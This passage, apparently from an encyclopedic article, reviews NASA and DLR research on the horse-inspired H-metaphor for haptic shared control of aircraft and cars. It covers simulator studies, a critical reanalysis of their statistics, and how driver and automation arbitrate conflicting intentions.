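Pointing at a place instead of typing its name makes it harder for the pilot to select the wrong one, though this depends heavily on a clear display. If several procedures start at the same point, the pilot needs another signal to choose between them.

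On an approach in poor visibility, the pilot must either confirm at the decision height that it is safe to land or climb away. Conventional automation can continue to the runway by itself, but H-Mode abandoned the approach unless the pilot gave an input at this height. Goodrich and colleagues applied the same principle to other major transitions. The system first gave the pilot increasingly obvious cues, and if the pilot still did not respond, it switched to the more cautious option.

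The more cautious option depends on the circumstances. Climbing away is usually safer than landing on a runway that nobody has checked. If the pilot missed a turn during the cruise, the 2007 design gave loud warnings and kept the aircraft on its existing heading as long as nothing was in the way. If the pilot still did not react, the system would eventually treat them as incapacitated, announce this, and land at the nearest airport.

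### The haptic flight control system

NASA changed the H-Mode's name as it developed the design. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System*, a paper on tests in a moving simulator, still used the original name. By 2011, Goodrich, Schutte and Williams were calling it the Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System, in *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update*, and a 2012 paper used the name Haptic Flight Control System. The designers still acknowledged the horse as their inspiration and referred to tight and loose rein.

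More of the communication now went through buttons. To join a route, the pilot pointed the aircraft at it and pulled a trigger on the stick, a method called "point to program". A second button cycled through the options if there were several, and a third returned the aircraft to tight rein. If the pilot pulled the trigger while pointing at nothing in particular, the aircraft held its current direction. Similarly, the pilot could adjust the throttle while watching the predicted arrival time at the next waypoint, then pull a trigger on the throttle to have the automation keep to that time.

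When the aircraft was holding a direction, a moderate push on the stick adjusted the direction, and a stronger push ended automatic control. This is more convenient than two separate controls, but a pilot who pushed too hard could leave loose rein without meaning to, which is a form of the mode confusion the project set out to prevent. The change in the stick's feel should help the pilot notice the switch.

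The designers hoped that small aircraft could become almost as easy to use as cars, with about 40 hours of training instead of the roughly 150 it took to become a private pilot qualified to fly on instruments. In support, Goodrich and colleagues cite a simulator study in which seven novices used simplified controls with a display of the path ahead. All seven took off, flew a circuit and landed on their first attempt, without training. The result is encouraging for the inner control loop, but it is not evidence for the haptic part of the design, because a similar inner loop would also make flying easier with an ordinary stick.

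The inner loop was also the part the designers were least sure they could build for real use. In existing certified aircraft, some failures of the electronic controls left the pilot to fly by hand without them, which would be unacceptable for someone with 40 hours of training.

### Five pilots in turbulence

Pointing an aircraft at a target takes a steady hand, so the researchers worried that turbulence would make the method impractical. They tested it with five pilots in a NASA simulator with a moving cockpit. Each pilot flew in calm air with the motion on, in turbulence with the motion off, and in turbulence with the motion on. The condition without motion represented a remote operator, who sits still while the aircraft shakes.

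The pilots did six basic tasks, such as pointing at a route to join it, holding a direction and resolving a conflict. They rated each task on the Cooper-Harper scale, a standard measure of how easy an aircraft is to handle, where lower is better. Turbulence typically made the ratings slightly worse, but the pilots did not find the extra work objectionable. All five said the system was easy or very easy to learn.

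With so few people, this was only a check for obvious defects in the method. The pilots also thought turbulence caused less extra work than they would expect with a conventional interface, but they did not fly one for comparison.

### The comparison with 24 pilots

NASA's largest test compared the haptic system with manual flight and full automation. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams published the details in 2012 in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*. Twenty-four pilots each spent 12 hours over two days training and flying. Each pilot made four flights between airports on a fictitious island in a desktop simulator, trying all three conditions and repeating one.

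In the manual condition, the pilot steered through a series of rings on the display. In full automation, the aircraft followed the planned route and the pilot watched, making any changes on a tablet computer. The haptic condition used a simplified version of the system, also called segment-based automation. It flew each straight section and released control at the end. The pilot then steered onto the next section and pulled the trigger to hand control back. In all conditions, speed was automatic, and a stick vibration and a sound warned the pilot before each turn.

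The pilots also had to spot dots in the view outside and do sums. In one flight, the automation switched itself off without an alert. The main results were:

| Measure | Haptic | Full automation | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by, flying only | 15 pilots | 6 pilots | 3 pilots |
| Preferred by, with the extra tasks | 16 pilots | 7 pilots | 1 pilot |
| Mean time to notice the failure | 26.4 s | 117.0 s | – |
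| Correct answers about the flight | 149 of 224 | 138 of 224 | – |
| Self-rated awareness of progress along the route | 16.9 | 15.3 | – |
| Mental demand, where lower is better | 12.5 | – | 16.6 |
| Effort, where lower is better | 12.5 | – | 15.6 |

The most striking result is that people took about a minute and a half longer to notice a failure under full automation than in the haptic condition, but this rests on only 16 cases, and the printed figures are consistent with eight in each condition. The standard deviation was 116.78 seconds under full automation, as large as the mean, compared with 7.44 seconds in the haptic condition. Detection times can't be negative, so a spread this large means that a few people probably took several minutes while others were fairly quick.

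Schutte and colleagues report the difference as significant, with t(14) = –2.19 and p < 0.05. Their t-test assumes a similar spread in both groups. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, has only about 7 degrees of freedom here and gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The haptic system may well have helped, but the size of the benefit remains very uncertain.

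The failure also looked different in the two conditions. Under full automation, the aircraft stayed in its turn and flew in circles until the pilot noticed. In the haptic condition, the pilot finished the turn by hand, tried to hand over to the automation, and found that it would not engage. Regular handovers therefore let the pilot check whether the automation is working. They might not help as much with a failure halfway along a straight section, when the pilot has no reason to touch the trigger.

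The pilots clearly favoured the haptic condition. For flying only, 15 chose it, 6 chose full automation and 3 chose the remaining condition. If the pilots had no preference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The lead over full automation is less certain. A split of 15 to 6 or wider would occur by chance about 8% of the time, although the published analysis gives a figure below 1% for this comparison.

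The haptic system was less mentally demanding than manual flight and took less effort, and both differences were large, with t-values above 4. In the earlier summary by Goodrich and colleagues, the pilots ranked full automation as the least work and manual flight as the most, and never put the haptic system at either end. The researchers called this a "Goldilocks" level of workload. Schutte (2012) connects it to the Yerkes-Dodson law in *Naturalistic Flight Deck*, a set of slides for a NASA review. According to that law, people perform best at moderate levels of arousal. But a system that gives the pilot a moderate amount to do would rank in the middle whether or not that amount was best.

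On the detailed workload scales, the haptic system and full automation did not differ significantly in mental demand or effort. This favours the haptic design, because its pilots were flying every turn themselves. However, a study of this size could miss a modest difference, so the result doesn't establish that the workload was equal.

The researchers measured pilots' awareness by blanking the screens at unexpected moments and asking questions such as what the next waypoint was. Pilots answered 67% of the questions about the flight correctly with the haptic system and 62% with full automation, a difference that was not significant. The paper gives the test statistic as 1.73, but its counts give 1.17, which is also not significant.

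The pilots rated themselves more aware with the haptic system, but of the three ratings that the paper compares, only awareness of progress along the route differed significantly. Its t-value of 2.00 is right at the threshold, so an ordinary correction for testing three ratings would make the difference non-significant. Schutte and colleagues suggest that the objective test had too few questions to detect a real difference. That is plausible, but it means the main evidence for the project's central claim, that regular involvement keeps people aware, is how aware the pilots felt.

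The ratings of awareness and workload share a further statistical problem. Each condition had 32 flights, so a comparison of two conditions covers 64, and the paper reports its results as t(62). This treats the 64 flights as if each had a different pilot, but there were only 24 pilots, and eight of them flew any given condition twice. Counting the repeats as new people makes the results look more certain than they are. However, the same pilots also flew both conditions, and ignoring that usually makes a real difference harder to detect. The large workload differences from manual flight would probably survive a better analysis, but the borderline result on awareness might not.

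NASA's accounts differ on whether the pilots were instrument-rated, meaning qualified to fly without seeing outside. The 2011 summary and the abstract of the 2012 paper say they were, but the paper's method section says they were not and reports that each had between 50 and 300 hours of flying. Schutte's slides also describe 24 pilots without the rating and with the same range of hours, so this version is more likely to be right. Such pilots are a reasonable sample for personal aircraft, but they are very different from the airline crews whose problems had prompted the research, who have thousands of hours of practice with automation.

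The experiment mainly compared ways of dividing the flying between pilot and automation, and found that pilots liked to do the turns and leave the straight sections to the machine. It reveals little about the effect of touch itself, because the stick vibrated before turns in every condition. It also could not test whether the haptic system reduces mode confusion, because the full automation was much simpler than an airliner's. It followed one plan, and had neither the keyboard nor the many autopilot modes that had confused pilots in the 1990s.

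### A step backwards?

Perhaps the most common criticism of the design, according to Schutte and colleagues, was that it can look like a return to the past, because it makes pilots use the stick again when those in modern airliners rarely need to touch it. Critics asked why the pilot should steer at all when the machine could fly to a given destination like a chauffeur.

NASA replied that flights do not always go to plan. Weather is hard to predict, people make mistakes in designing and operating aircraft, and a human can find common-sense solutions that a machine cannot. Pilots can do this only if they are following the flight, so the design gives them a small but meaningful job at regular intervals. Goodrich and colleagues also cited the 24-pilot study and concluded that segment-based automation was "a significant step forwards".

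The study answers part of the objection. Pilots did not resent using the stick, and steering the turns was much less work than flying by hand throughout. But the critics are concerned about safety, and a preference among 24 people in a desktop simulator can't settle that. Safety depends on how often a pilot has to step in when the automation fails, and on whether steering a few turns per flight keeps the pilot ready to do so. If the automation hardly ever fails, the extra involvement mostly adds chances for pilot error.

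One such error is forgetting the next turn. Schutte and colleagues called this a potential "Achilles Heel", because people are poor at remembering to do something later, especially when they are distracted. They proposed that the automation prompt the pilot before a turn, again when it is due, and more insistently if the pilot misses it. In an example from the 2007 report, a pilot is watching a film and then starts to change the route because of a storm. When a turn becomes urgent, the planning display fades and takes no more input until the pilot has made the turn.

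If these reminders always work, pilots may stop keeping track of the route and wait for the next one. The 2007 report warned against turning the pilot into a "meat-servo" who responds only to cues. This is a version of Bainbridge's irony, since a reliable reminder encourages the inattention it is meant to correct. The 24-pilot study could not measure the effect because the warnings worked in every condition. Schutte and colleagues planned a later test in which the warnings would fail.

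### What became of the work after 2012

In early 2012, the project usually had two and a half full-time staff plus a support contractor, according to Schutte, who lists Honeywell, Toyota's aviation arm, DLR and the US defence research agency DARPA among the interested parties. The team next planned to have 12 people compare the haptic system with a conventional combination of stick, autopilot panel and flight management system. This would have been a fairer test of the original complaint about airliners. The team then planned a further comparison in a more realistic cockpit.

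The ideas reappeared under another name in 2016, in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)* by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams. The stick and throttle were still the only means of moving the aircraft, and the pilot still had to join each section of the route, with the formula "align, select, trigger". The paper's evidence was the same 24-pilot experiment, but it now described the participants as experienced pilots without an instrument rating.

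SAFEdeck changed what happened when a pilot forgot a turn. If the pilot did nothing at the end of a section, the automation would make a planned turn and sound a warning that took real effort to silence, so that pilots would not come to depend on the feature. If the pilot also missed the next turn, the automation would declare an emergency and land the aircraft. Compared with the 2007 design, this reduces the harm from a single lapse but brings back some of the "set it and forget it" automation that the project had tried to avoid.

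The firm grip also lost some of its original role. The preferred way to take over was now a button, and a pilot who used force would set off a caution. The paper proposed that holding down the trigger could cause the automation to level the aircraft and ignore the stick, because a disoriented pilot tends to grip it tightly. In the 2003 memorandum, a tight grip had meant that the person wanted more control. Both readings are plausible, which is a good reason not to use grip alone to determine who is flying.

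In 2016, the next steps were still to build the complete design and test it with pilots and non-pilots. The SAFEdeck paper appears to be the last in NASA's series on the aircraft version. At Delft, Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues worked on a narrower part of the problem in *Flying by Feeling*. They evaluated three designs that used active control devices to let pilots feel when an aircraft's protection system was about to limit or overrule their inputs.

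## The first car prototypes in the simulator, 2006 to 2008

While NASA was developing its aircraft version, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) was applying the H-metaphor to cars. *Prospective Engineering of Vehicle Automation with Design Metaphors* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2007) describes an early result that combined lane keeping, help at the lane edge and speed assistance. A second project, H-Mode II, added tight and loose rein and brought in ergonomists from the Technical University of Munich. *Haptisches Feedback im Spektrum von Fahrerassistenz und Automation* (Schieben, Damböck and colleagues, 2008) reports that DLR developed steering and speed control together, while Munich worked out speed control in more detail.

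Both teams used an active side-stick in place of the steering wheel and pedals. Wheels and pedals were shaped by old mechanical constraints, such as the cable that once ran from the accelerator to the engine. An electronic link removes those constraints. As in some aircraft, it also removes useful sensations unless a motor recreates them. For example, an experienced driver can tell that the road is slippery when the steering feels unusually light.

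The motor can give the driver feedback through force or position. With force feedback, the driver controls the car through the position of the stick, and the motor responds with a force that reflects what the car is doing. With position feedback, the driver controls the car by how hard they push, and the stick moves to show how the car has responded. Schieben and colleagues note that position feedback suits people's existing skills, because ordinary objects also move in response to a push.

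### The two reins as stiffness

DLR's tight rein and loose rein differed mainly in how strongly the stick pushed. Heesen, Kelsch and colleagues (2010), in *Haptisch-multimodale Interaktion für hochautomatisierte, kooperative Fahrzeugführung bei Fahrstreifenwechsel-, Brems- und Ausweichmanövern*, describe light forces in tight rein and higher forces in loose rein. They started from the idea of shared control through a single device, citing work by Griffiths and Gillespie at the University of Michigan.

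A simple model, written here for a steering wheel, shows how one change in strength can produce two ways of driving:

motor's torque = stiffness × (desired angle − actual angle)

total steering torque = driver's torque + motor's torque

As in NASA's aircraft stick, the motor behaves like a spring, which here connects the wheel to the angle the automation wants.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not DLR's settings. Suppose the automation's target steering-wheel angle for a bend is 15 degrees, but the driver holds the wheel at 5 degrees to keep clear of a cyclist. With a stiffness of 0.05 newton-metres per degree, the 10-degree gap makes the motor pull with 0.5 newton-metres. At a wheel rim 20 centimetres from the centre, that is about the weight of 250 grams. With a stiffness of 0.4, the motor pulls with 4 newton-metres, or about the weight of two kilograms at the rim. The driver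 can resist either pull, but the stronger one takes deliberate effort.

A car's steering tends to straighten itself, here with a torque of 0.1 newton-metres for every degree of turn. If the driver lets go, the wheel settles where this torque balances the motor's.

| | Tight rein (stiffness 0.05) | Loose rein (stiffness 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Motor's pull when the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees from the desired angle | 0.5 Nm | 4 Nm |
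| Angle at which a released wheel settles, if the automation wants 15 degrees | 5 degrees | 12 degrees |

In loose rein the car steers itself most of the way round the bend, and in tight rein only a third of the way. In both settings the car will run wide if the driver does nothing. If the automation picks the wrong angle, the high stiffness makes it pull towards that angle just as firmly.

Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, used this kind of spring in an experiment. Its stiffness was 1.2 newton-metres per radian, or about 0.02 per degree, which is softer than the tight rein in the example. They also capped the motor's torque at 0.82 newton-metres, so the resistance stopped growing once the wheel was about 39 degrees from the desired angle. Without a cap, a driver swerving in an emergency would meet the most resistance when they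 needed to turn furthest.

Eleven people drove a simulated car at 15 miles per hour along a winding road with obstacles on its centre line. The automation used a motor to steer along the line but could not detect the obstacles, so the drivers had to steer around them against its pull. With the motor's help, they followed the line at least 30% more accurately. In one experiment, the screen was blank unless the driver pressed a key for a one-second glimpse of the road, and the help reduced visual demand by 29%. In another, drivers responded to tones 18 milliseconds faster with the help, a very small gain. The experiments support the idea that a weak force can relieve a driver who remains in charge, at least at low speed.

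### Agreeing on a speed

The Munich team began by asking staff and students what they would expect from a vehicle that behaved like a good-natured, trained horse. It created situations in which the driver's preferred speed differed from the automation's. In tight rein, people expected to keep full control at all times and the automation to give only hints.

The resulting design calculated a maximum acceptable speed from the legal limit, visibility and road conditions. Suppose this speed is 50 km/h. Below it, the stick feels like an ordinary spring-loaded control. At 50, the driver feels a distinct step in resistance and must push increasingly hard to go faster. If the car reaches a speed that the automation classes as dangerous, the stick also vibrates, but the driver can still go faster by continuing to push.

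In loose rein, the automation held the speed, which the driver could choose within a range. If the range was 40 to 60 km/h, the driver could choose 55. If fog then lowered the upper limit to 45, the car would automatically slow to 45.

The team had two ideas for setting the speed in loose rein. In one, the driver brought the car to the desired speed by hand and the automation then held it, as participants in NASA's distance-keeping study had set a gap before handing over. The other, called the "tick dialogue", worked like the buttons of a cruise control. The driver gave a short tick on the stick to ask for the next speed step, and the automation could make proposals in the same way. The car changed speed only after this exchange, and the driver could make fine adjustments by moving the stick continuously.

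Schieben and colleagues saw an advantage in the hand-set speed because the stick would feel similar in tight and loose rein. The tick dialogue alerts drivers to a disagreement before the car acts on it, but they have to learn what the ticks mean. In April 2008 the Munich group was still programming both versions for a test with 12 people.

### The virtual gravel pit

DLR gave particular attention to what should happen when a car drifts out of its lane. Its answer was the "virtual gravel pit", a sequence of signals that becomes stronger as the car crosses the edge:

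1. The driver feels a tick, a brief step in force that draws attention to the edge.
2. The stick vibrates as a warning.
3. The stick pushes back towards the middle of the lane, and the automation also acts to slow the car.

Outside participants had described a similar sequence in 2006, when DLR asked them what they would expect from an H-Mode vehicle. This order gives the driver time to correct a small lapse before the automation intervenes. The final push also indicates a direction, which a vibration does not.

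The gravel pit worked in both tight rein and loose rein, with stronger forces in loose rein. The vibration had the same strength and frequency in both, since leaving the road is equally dangerous whoever is doing most of the steering. The strength of the steering force therefore indicated how much the automation was contributing, and the vibration indicated danger. In NASA's first draft of the touch vocabulary, vibration had indicated both.

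Loose rein also included double ticks, for example to settle which branch to take at a fork. DLR left these out of tight rein for the time being because extra signals on the same stick might overload a driver who is already steering actively.

The gravel pit treats leaving the lane as a mistake by the driver. Pulling out to avoid a pothole triggers the same sequence, so the design also needs a way to distinguish deliberate departures from accidental ones. DLR worked on this problem in its later research on lane changes and emergency manoeuvres.

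### What the first drivers expected and felt

DLR tried out the two reins with members of the public over two days. On the first day, participants practised driving with the stick. On the second, the researchers explained the idea of the reins and asked participants to use the theatre system to show what they expected. Participants then drove the programmed version, first without an explanation and then with one. After that, they moved to a simulator with a moving cabin.

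All the participants understood the idea. In tight rein, they expected to glance at other tasks only briefly, as in an ordinary car. In loose rein, they expected to be able to make phone calls, use the navigation system or even work on a laptop. The laptop expectation suggests that the metaphor could mislead drivers, because DLR's loose rein still required some steering in every bend, which is hard to do while typing.

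Schieben and colleagues published interim results from eight people. The first five rows below use a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better. The control rating uses a ten-point scale, where a higher number means the participant felt the car had more of the control. The last two rows come from the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and cover driving while doing a search task.

| Rating | Manual | Tight rein | Loose rein |
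|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | – | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| Safe | – | 4.88 | 5.63 |
| Pleasant | – | 4.88 | 5.38 |
| Easy to learn | – | 5.50 | 5.75 |
| Clear without having to think | – | 5.50 | 5.63 |
| Control lies with the car | – | 4.13 | 6.63 |
| Effort, where lower is better | 13.69 | 12.19 | 9.67 |
| Mental demand, where lower is better | 14.44 | 14.31 | 9.25 |

The control rating gave the clearest result, with the two settings 2.5 points apart and little variation within each (standard deviations of 0.70 and 0.53). Changing the strength of the forces was evidently enough to make people feel that control had shifted.

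Tight rein barely reduced mental demand, which fell by only 0.13 points compared with manual driving. Ratings of its usefulness also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.93 compared with 0.93 for loose rein, so some participants must have found the light forces much more useful than others did. Because tight rein is meant to leave the driver in charge, the designers should perhaps have expected a small effect on workload. Its benefit would then have to come from safer driving, which is harder to demonstrate on an empty road.

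### Ten drivers at four levels of automation

The fuller account by Flemisch and colleagues covers ten participants, five men and five women aged 18 to 59. It appears to describe the same study at a later stage, so the eight people above are probably not separate evidence.

The participants drove along the right-hand lane of a winding two-way road, 3.5 kilometres long, with a speed limit of 50 km/h and no other traffic. At the limit, a run would take just over four minutes. Everyone drove at four levels, which the researchers had chosen to span the range from manual to fully automated driving:

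| Level | What the automation did | What was left to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | All steering and speed control with the stick |
| Tight rein | Pulled slightly towards the lane, and pushed back slightly above the speed limit | Most of the driving |
| Loose rein | Did the same with much stronger forces | Some force in bends and to accelerate |
| Full automation | All steering and speed control | Nothing, and the driver could let go of the stick |

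The participants drove each level once with a search task and once without. In the task, a place name appeared on a monitor to the lower right of the driver, who had to find it among 19 others on a map and read out the number beside it. A new search followed each answer, and the participants worked on the task whenever the driving allowed. The number of completed searches therefore roughly measures how much attention the driving left free.

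Participants completed an average of 6.6 searches in manual driving and 35.2 in full automation, and the number rose with each step up in automation. The fully automated car drove more slowly, which gave people longer to search, but this can explain only a little of the difference. The mean speeds plotted in the paper all lie between 32 and 41 km/h, so the slowest runs lasted at most about 28% longer than the fastest, while the number of searches increased more than fivefold.

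Reported effort fell as automation increased. Mental demand was fairly high in manual driving and tight rein and lower in loose rein and full automation, as in the interim results. Frustration was low overall but highest in loose rein. Flemisch and colleagues attribute this to one participant who had trouble with how much authority the automation took. One case among ten participants is too few to estimate how common such trouble is, but strong forces on a shared control are a likely cause, and an average over ten people could easily hide it.

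The cars also held their lane position more precisely as automation increased, measured by the standard deviation of their sideways position. This result reflects the controller more than the driver, because a stiffer spring holds the car closer to its target line whether or not anyone is paying attention. Loose rein was less precise than full automation because the driver could still influence the path.

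Participants rated the automated settings well for being useful, easy to understand, safe and pleasant compared with manual driving. Full automation was rated remarkably well. However, participants gave these ratings before any of them had seen full automation fail, and in a simulator, where a mistake could not hurt anyone.

All of these comparisons use manual driving with a stick as the baseline. The participants had practised with the stick, but most drivers have spent years with a wheel and pedals. In an ordinary car they might have had more attention to spare for the searches and stayed in lane better, which would shrink the apparent benefit of automation. The comparison between loose rein and full automation is less affected, since neither required much skill with the stick.

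### The failure in a bend

At the end of each participant's last run, the automation failed in a bend and a warning sounded. The five people driving in full automation all left the road. The five in loose rein took over in time to stay on it, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this extreme if the setting made no difference. Five of the ten drivers left the road, and there are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten. Only two of these choices put everyone from one setting in the group that left the road, either all five in full automation or all five in loose rein. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 252, or about 0.008, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

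The size of the effect is much less certain. If five out of five drivers recover, the 95% confidence interval for the true recovery rate runs from about 48% to 100%. By the same calculation, up to about 52% of drivers in full automation might recover in a larger test. The result also depends on what counts as a recovery. The simulated road was empty, but on a real road a car in the opposite lane could hit oncoming traffic. If two of the loose-rein drivers had crossed the line and been counted as failures, there would be three recoveries with a loose rein and none in full automation, with a p-value of about 0.17.

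A bend leaves little time for a takeover. If its radius is 100 metres, for example, a car that goes straight on is 2 metres off its line after 20 metres, which takes less than two seconds at 40 km/h. A driver in loose rein is already holding the stick, but one who has let go has to find it, grip it and work out how far to push it before the car reaches the edge.

The result is hard to interpret mainly because only drivers in full automation could take their hands off the stick, so the two groups differed in where their hands could be as well as in how much they steered. Loose rein may have helped by keeping drivers more aware of the road, or only by keeping a hand on the stick. A third group that used full automation but had to hold the stick could have helped separate these explanations. If that group had recovered as well as the drivers in loose rein, requiring drivers to hold the stick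 might have been enough, without any shared steering.

The location of the failure also favoured loose rein. A driver in that setting had to add some force in bends, so the automation failed when the driver's input was already needed. On a straight stretch, where the car held its lane almost by itself, a driver could have been holding the stick without doing much. The haptic system in NASA's later test with 24 pilots had a similar advantage.

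Unlike NASA's pilots, who had to notice the failure themselves, DLR's drivers heard a warning and then had to react within seconds. The drivers' success is therefore no evidence that feeling the automation through the stick helps a driver detect a silent failure, which is one of the main benefits claimed for the H-metaphor.

Flemisch and colleagues wrote that the data were preliminary, still needed proper statistical analysis and "should be used with caution". They concluded that highly automated driving with the person still involved might strike a better balance between relieving drivers and keeping them able to take over than full automation would. DLR next planned to put both institutes' prototypes into its research car, FASCar, and try them on a test track. The teams also still had to work out how a driver should move between the two reins, and what should happen when the driver's and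 the automation's goals conflicted.

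## How driver and automation settle disagreements, 2008 to 2014

In *Arbitration between Driver and Automation*, Kelsch (2012) uses a fork in the road to show how the goals of driver and automation can conflict. The driver steers left while the automation steers right. If the motor simply adds its torque to the driver's, equal and opposite torques cancel out and the car goes straight, between the two roads. A compromise can be worse than either choice, so driver and automation need a way to settle on one of them.

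The automation has intentions only in the sense that it rates some manoeuvres above others. *Balancierte Gestaltung kooperativer multimodaler Bedienkonzepte für Fahrerassistenz und Automation* (Kelsch, Heesen and colleagues, 2009) describes software that works out which manoeuvres are feasible at a given moment, such as following the car ahead or changing lanes, and rates each of them. The automation's preferred manoeuvre is the one with the highest rating. The others matter too, because software with only one option could only keep to it or yield to the driver when the driver disagrees.

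### From signal to decision

Arbitration is the procedure by which differing intentions of person and automation become one action. Kelsch calls it a "finite negotiation", which has to produce a joint intention and a suitable action in the time available. The word also has a technical use in electronics, where an arbiter decides which device may use a shared line, such as the data network in a car. Between a driver and an automated car, arbitration runs roughly like this:

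1. Something triggers it, such as a slower vehicle ahead.
2. Each side signals its intention. The automation may give a tick on the steering wheel, and the driver may steer, press a pedal or do nothing.
3. The other side yields, insists by pushing harder, or proposes a different manoeuvre.
4. A further trigger, at the latest the end of the available time, forces a decision, and the car carries out one manoeuvre.

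As the car approaches a fork, the automation might give a tick to the right and meet steady pressure to the left from the driver. If the left branch is also feasible, the automation can adopt it, which settles the disagreement before the car reaches the fork.

The automation has to work out what the driver intends, mostly from what their hands are doing. A switch gives the clearest signal. Using the indicator, for example, turns off the lane-departure warning. But a switch can express very little. The angle of the steering wheel carries more information, though in a car with mechanical steering the driver can't signal with the wheel without also turning the car. The automation can also measure the torque the driver's hands apply, but Kelsch notes that this measurement is very noisy under real conditions and needs filtering.

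If the car obeyed whichever side was pushing harder, the decision could also flicker between driver and automation many times a second when the two forces were nearly equal. One of Kelsch's remedies is hysteresis: it takes more to change a decision than to keep it. For illustration, a driver might need 3 newton-metres of torque to take the lead from the automation, then keep it until their torque fell below 1.

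### Action tension

Arbitration also needs a measure of urgency, because a suggestion to change lanes that helps 200 metres behind a lorry is useless at 10 metres. DLR called its measure action tension (*Handlungsspannung*). Heesen and colleagues intended it to combine the traffic situation, the grip of the road and the state of the driver. For their prototype, they simplified it to time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed.

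Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h, 50 metres behind another car at 80 km/h. The closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second:

time to collision = 50 m ÷ 11.1 m/s ≈ 4.5 s

If neither car changes speed, this figure falls by one second every second, and the tension rises. If the car behind slows to 80 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the cars are not on course to collide, even if the gap is only 10 metres. A system that used only time to collision would therefore register no tension while its driver was tailgating.

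Heesen and colleagues divided the approach into stages, with boundaries based on how long people and machines need to act. The prototype used an active steering wheel and an active accelerator pedal:

| Stage | What sets its start | Tight rein | Loose rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | When drivers typically decide to change lanes | No signal | Double tick on the steering wheel to suggest a lane change, if one is possible |
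| Medium | Reaction time of a distracted driver | Growing resistance in the accelerator | The same, but starting a second earlier |
| High | Reaction time of an attentive driver | Double tick on the accelerator, then growing vibration | The same, plus partial braking |
| Maximum | Last moment at which the automation can still act successfully | Full braking, or a swerve if it is too late to brake | The same |

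Suppose the driver in the example does nothing as the gap closes, and the lane to the left is free. In loose rein, they feel two short pulses to the left on the steering wheel, which are too weak to steer the car. The automation is offering a lane change so that the car can keep its speed, but leaves the decision to the driver. The accelerator then begins to push back against the driver's foot. Next it ticks twice and vibrates, and the car brakes gently. Finally, the car brakes fully. In tight rein, the driver gets no suggestion at first and no gentle braking, because the design assumes that they are already driving actively. (Kelsch and colleagues' 2009 account places the lane-change tick one stage later, together with the resistance in the accelerator.)

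The driver can end this sequence at any time by braking or changing lanes. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the system starts at whichever stage fits and skips the earlier signals.

Physics determines how long the last stage can wait. A car that has to brake away its closing speed needs a time to collision of at least:

closing speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

In the example, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared must begin no later than about 0.7 seconds before the expected collision, when the gap is just under 8 metres. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 100 km/h, the limit is about 1.7 seconds. Moving 2 metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds in either case, if the tyres can provide 5 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. A swerve can therefore still work at high closing speeds when it is too late to brake, while in the example braking remains possible for longer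 than swerving. Heesen and colleagues called the automatic swerve "relatively progressive" and noted that it required highly reliable sensors.

### What six drivers expected of a horse-like car

Heesen and colleagues tested the design with three women and three men, aged 23 to 50, in a simulator that did not move. They first explained the H-metaphor and asked the participants what they would expect of a car designed on it. The participants then rated how well various attributes would fit such a car, and did the same for an "electronic co-pilot" and for a "co-system", a more neutral term for an automated partner.

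The participants expected the horse-like car, more than the other two, to feel the operator and to let the operator feel its intentions. They also expected it to see its surroundings, hear, move safely, give simple visual or audible signs, and have a will of its own. The last expectation matters for arbitration because a driver who expects the car to have a will should be less surprised when it pushes back.

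The ratings for the horse also varied less between participants on almost every attribute. Heesen and colleagues suggest that the H-metaphor may produce a more concrete mental model. Part of the difference could also come from the procedure, because they had just introduced the H-metaphor to the participants and describe no similar introduction for the alternatives. With six participants, a real difference in spread is hard to distinguish from chance.

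The researchers next asked participants to imagine driving in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway when a slower vehicle appeared ahead, with the neighbouring lanes either free or blocked. Participants described what the car should do and demonstrated it by playing the automation themselves in the theatre system.

| Tension | Expected in tight rein | Expected in loose rein |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No intervention. Three people expected a warning tone and one an arrow showing the lane to take. | Four expected a sound, and one a sound, a visual signal and resistance in the accelerator. Five expected an automatic lane change by the end of this stage. |
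| Higher | Three expected a pulse or vibration on the steering wheel, and one resistance in the accelerator. | An automatic lane change |
| High, if the driver does nothing | Five expected the car to intervene, four of them by braking and one by swerving. | All six expected the car to intervene, three by braking and three by swerving. |

Almost everyone expected the signals to build up, starting with information and ending with an emergency manoeuvre. Even in tight rein, where the driver leads, five of the six expected the car to step in eventually rather than let an inactive driver crash.

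Heesen and colleagues had developed their prototype independently of these answers and concluded that it was largely consistent with them. They acknowledged that participants expected earlier automatic intervention in loose rein, and also expected sounds, which the designers had left out because cars already made too many. This description understates the difference over intervention. Five of the six participants thought that a car in loose rein would change lanes by itself, but the prototype only offered to. A driver who expected the car to change lanes would wait, then feel resistance in the accelerator, followed by braking.

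### What the drivers noticed

The same six people then drove the prototype while doing a visual task. They did the first runs without any explanation of how it worked. They rated both settings as useful and understandable, and loose rein tended to do better.

Participants had very little experience of the individual stages they rated. Kelsch and colleagues report that in 14 of 18 situations, mostly at low and medium tension, participants braked or changed lanes before the signals began. Those who judged the timing mostly found it about right. A few thought the signals came slightly late, but the other vehicles had appeared too suddenly for the system to warn them earlier.

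Participants recognised the lane-change tick in 5 of 12 situations, which is reasonable for a first encounter because missing a suggestion does little harm. Those who recognised it understood what it meant, and nobody found it annoying. Most participants never consciously noticed the resistance in the accelerator, which started too weakly and grew too gradually. Their feet may also have adapted to it. All participants noticed the double tick and vibration on the pedal at high tension.

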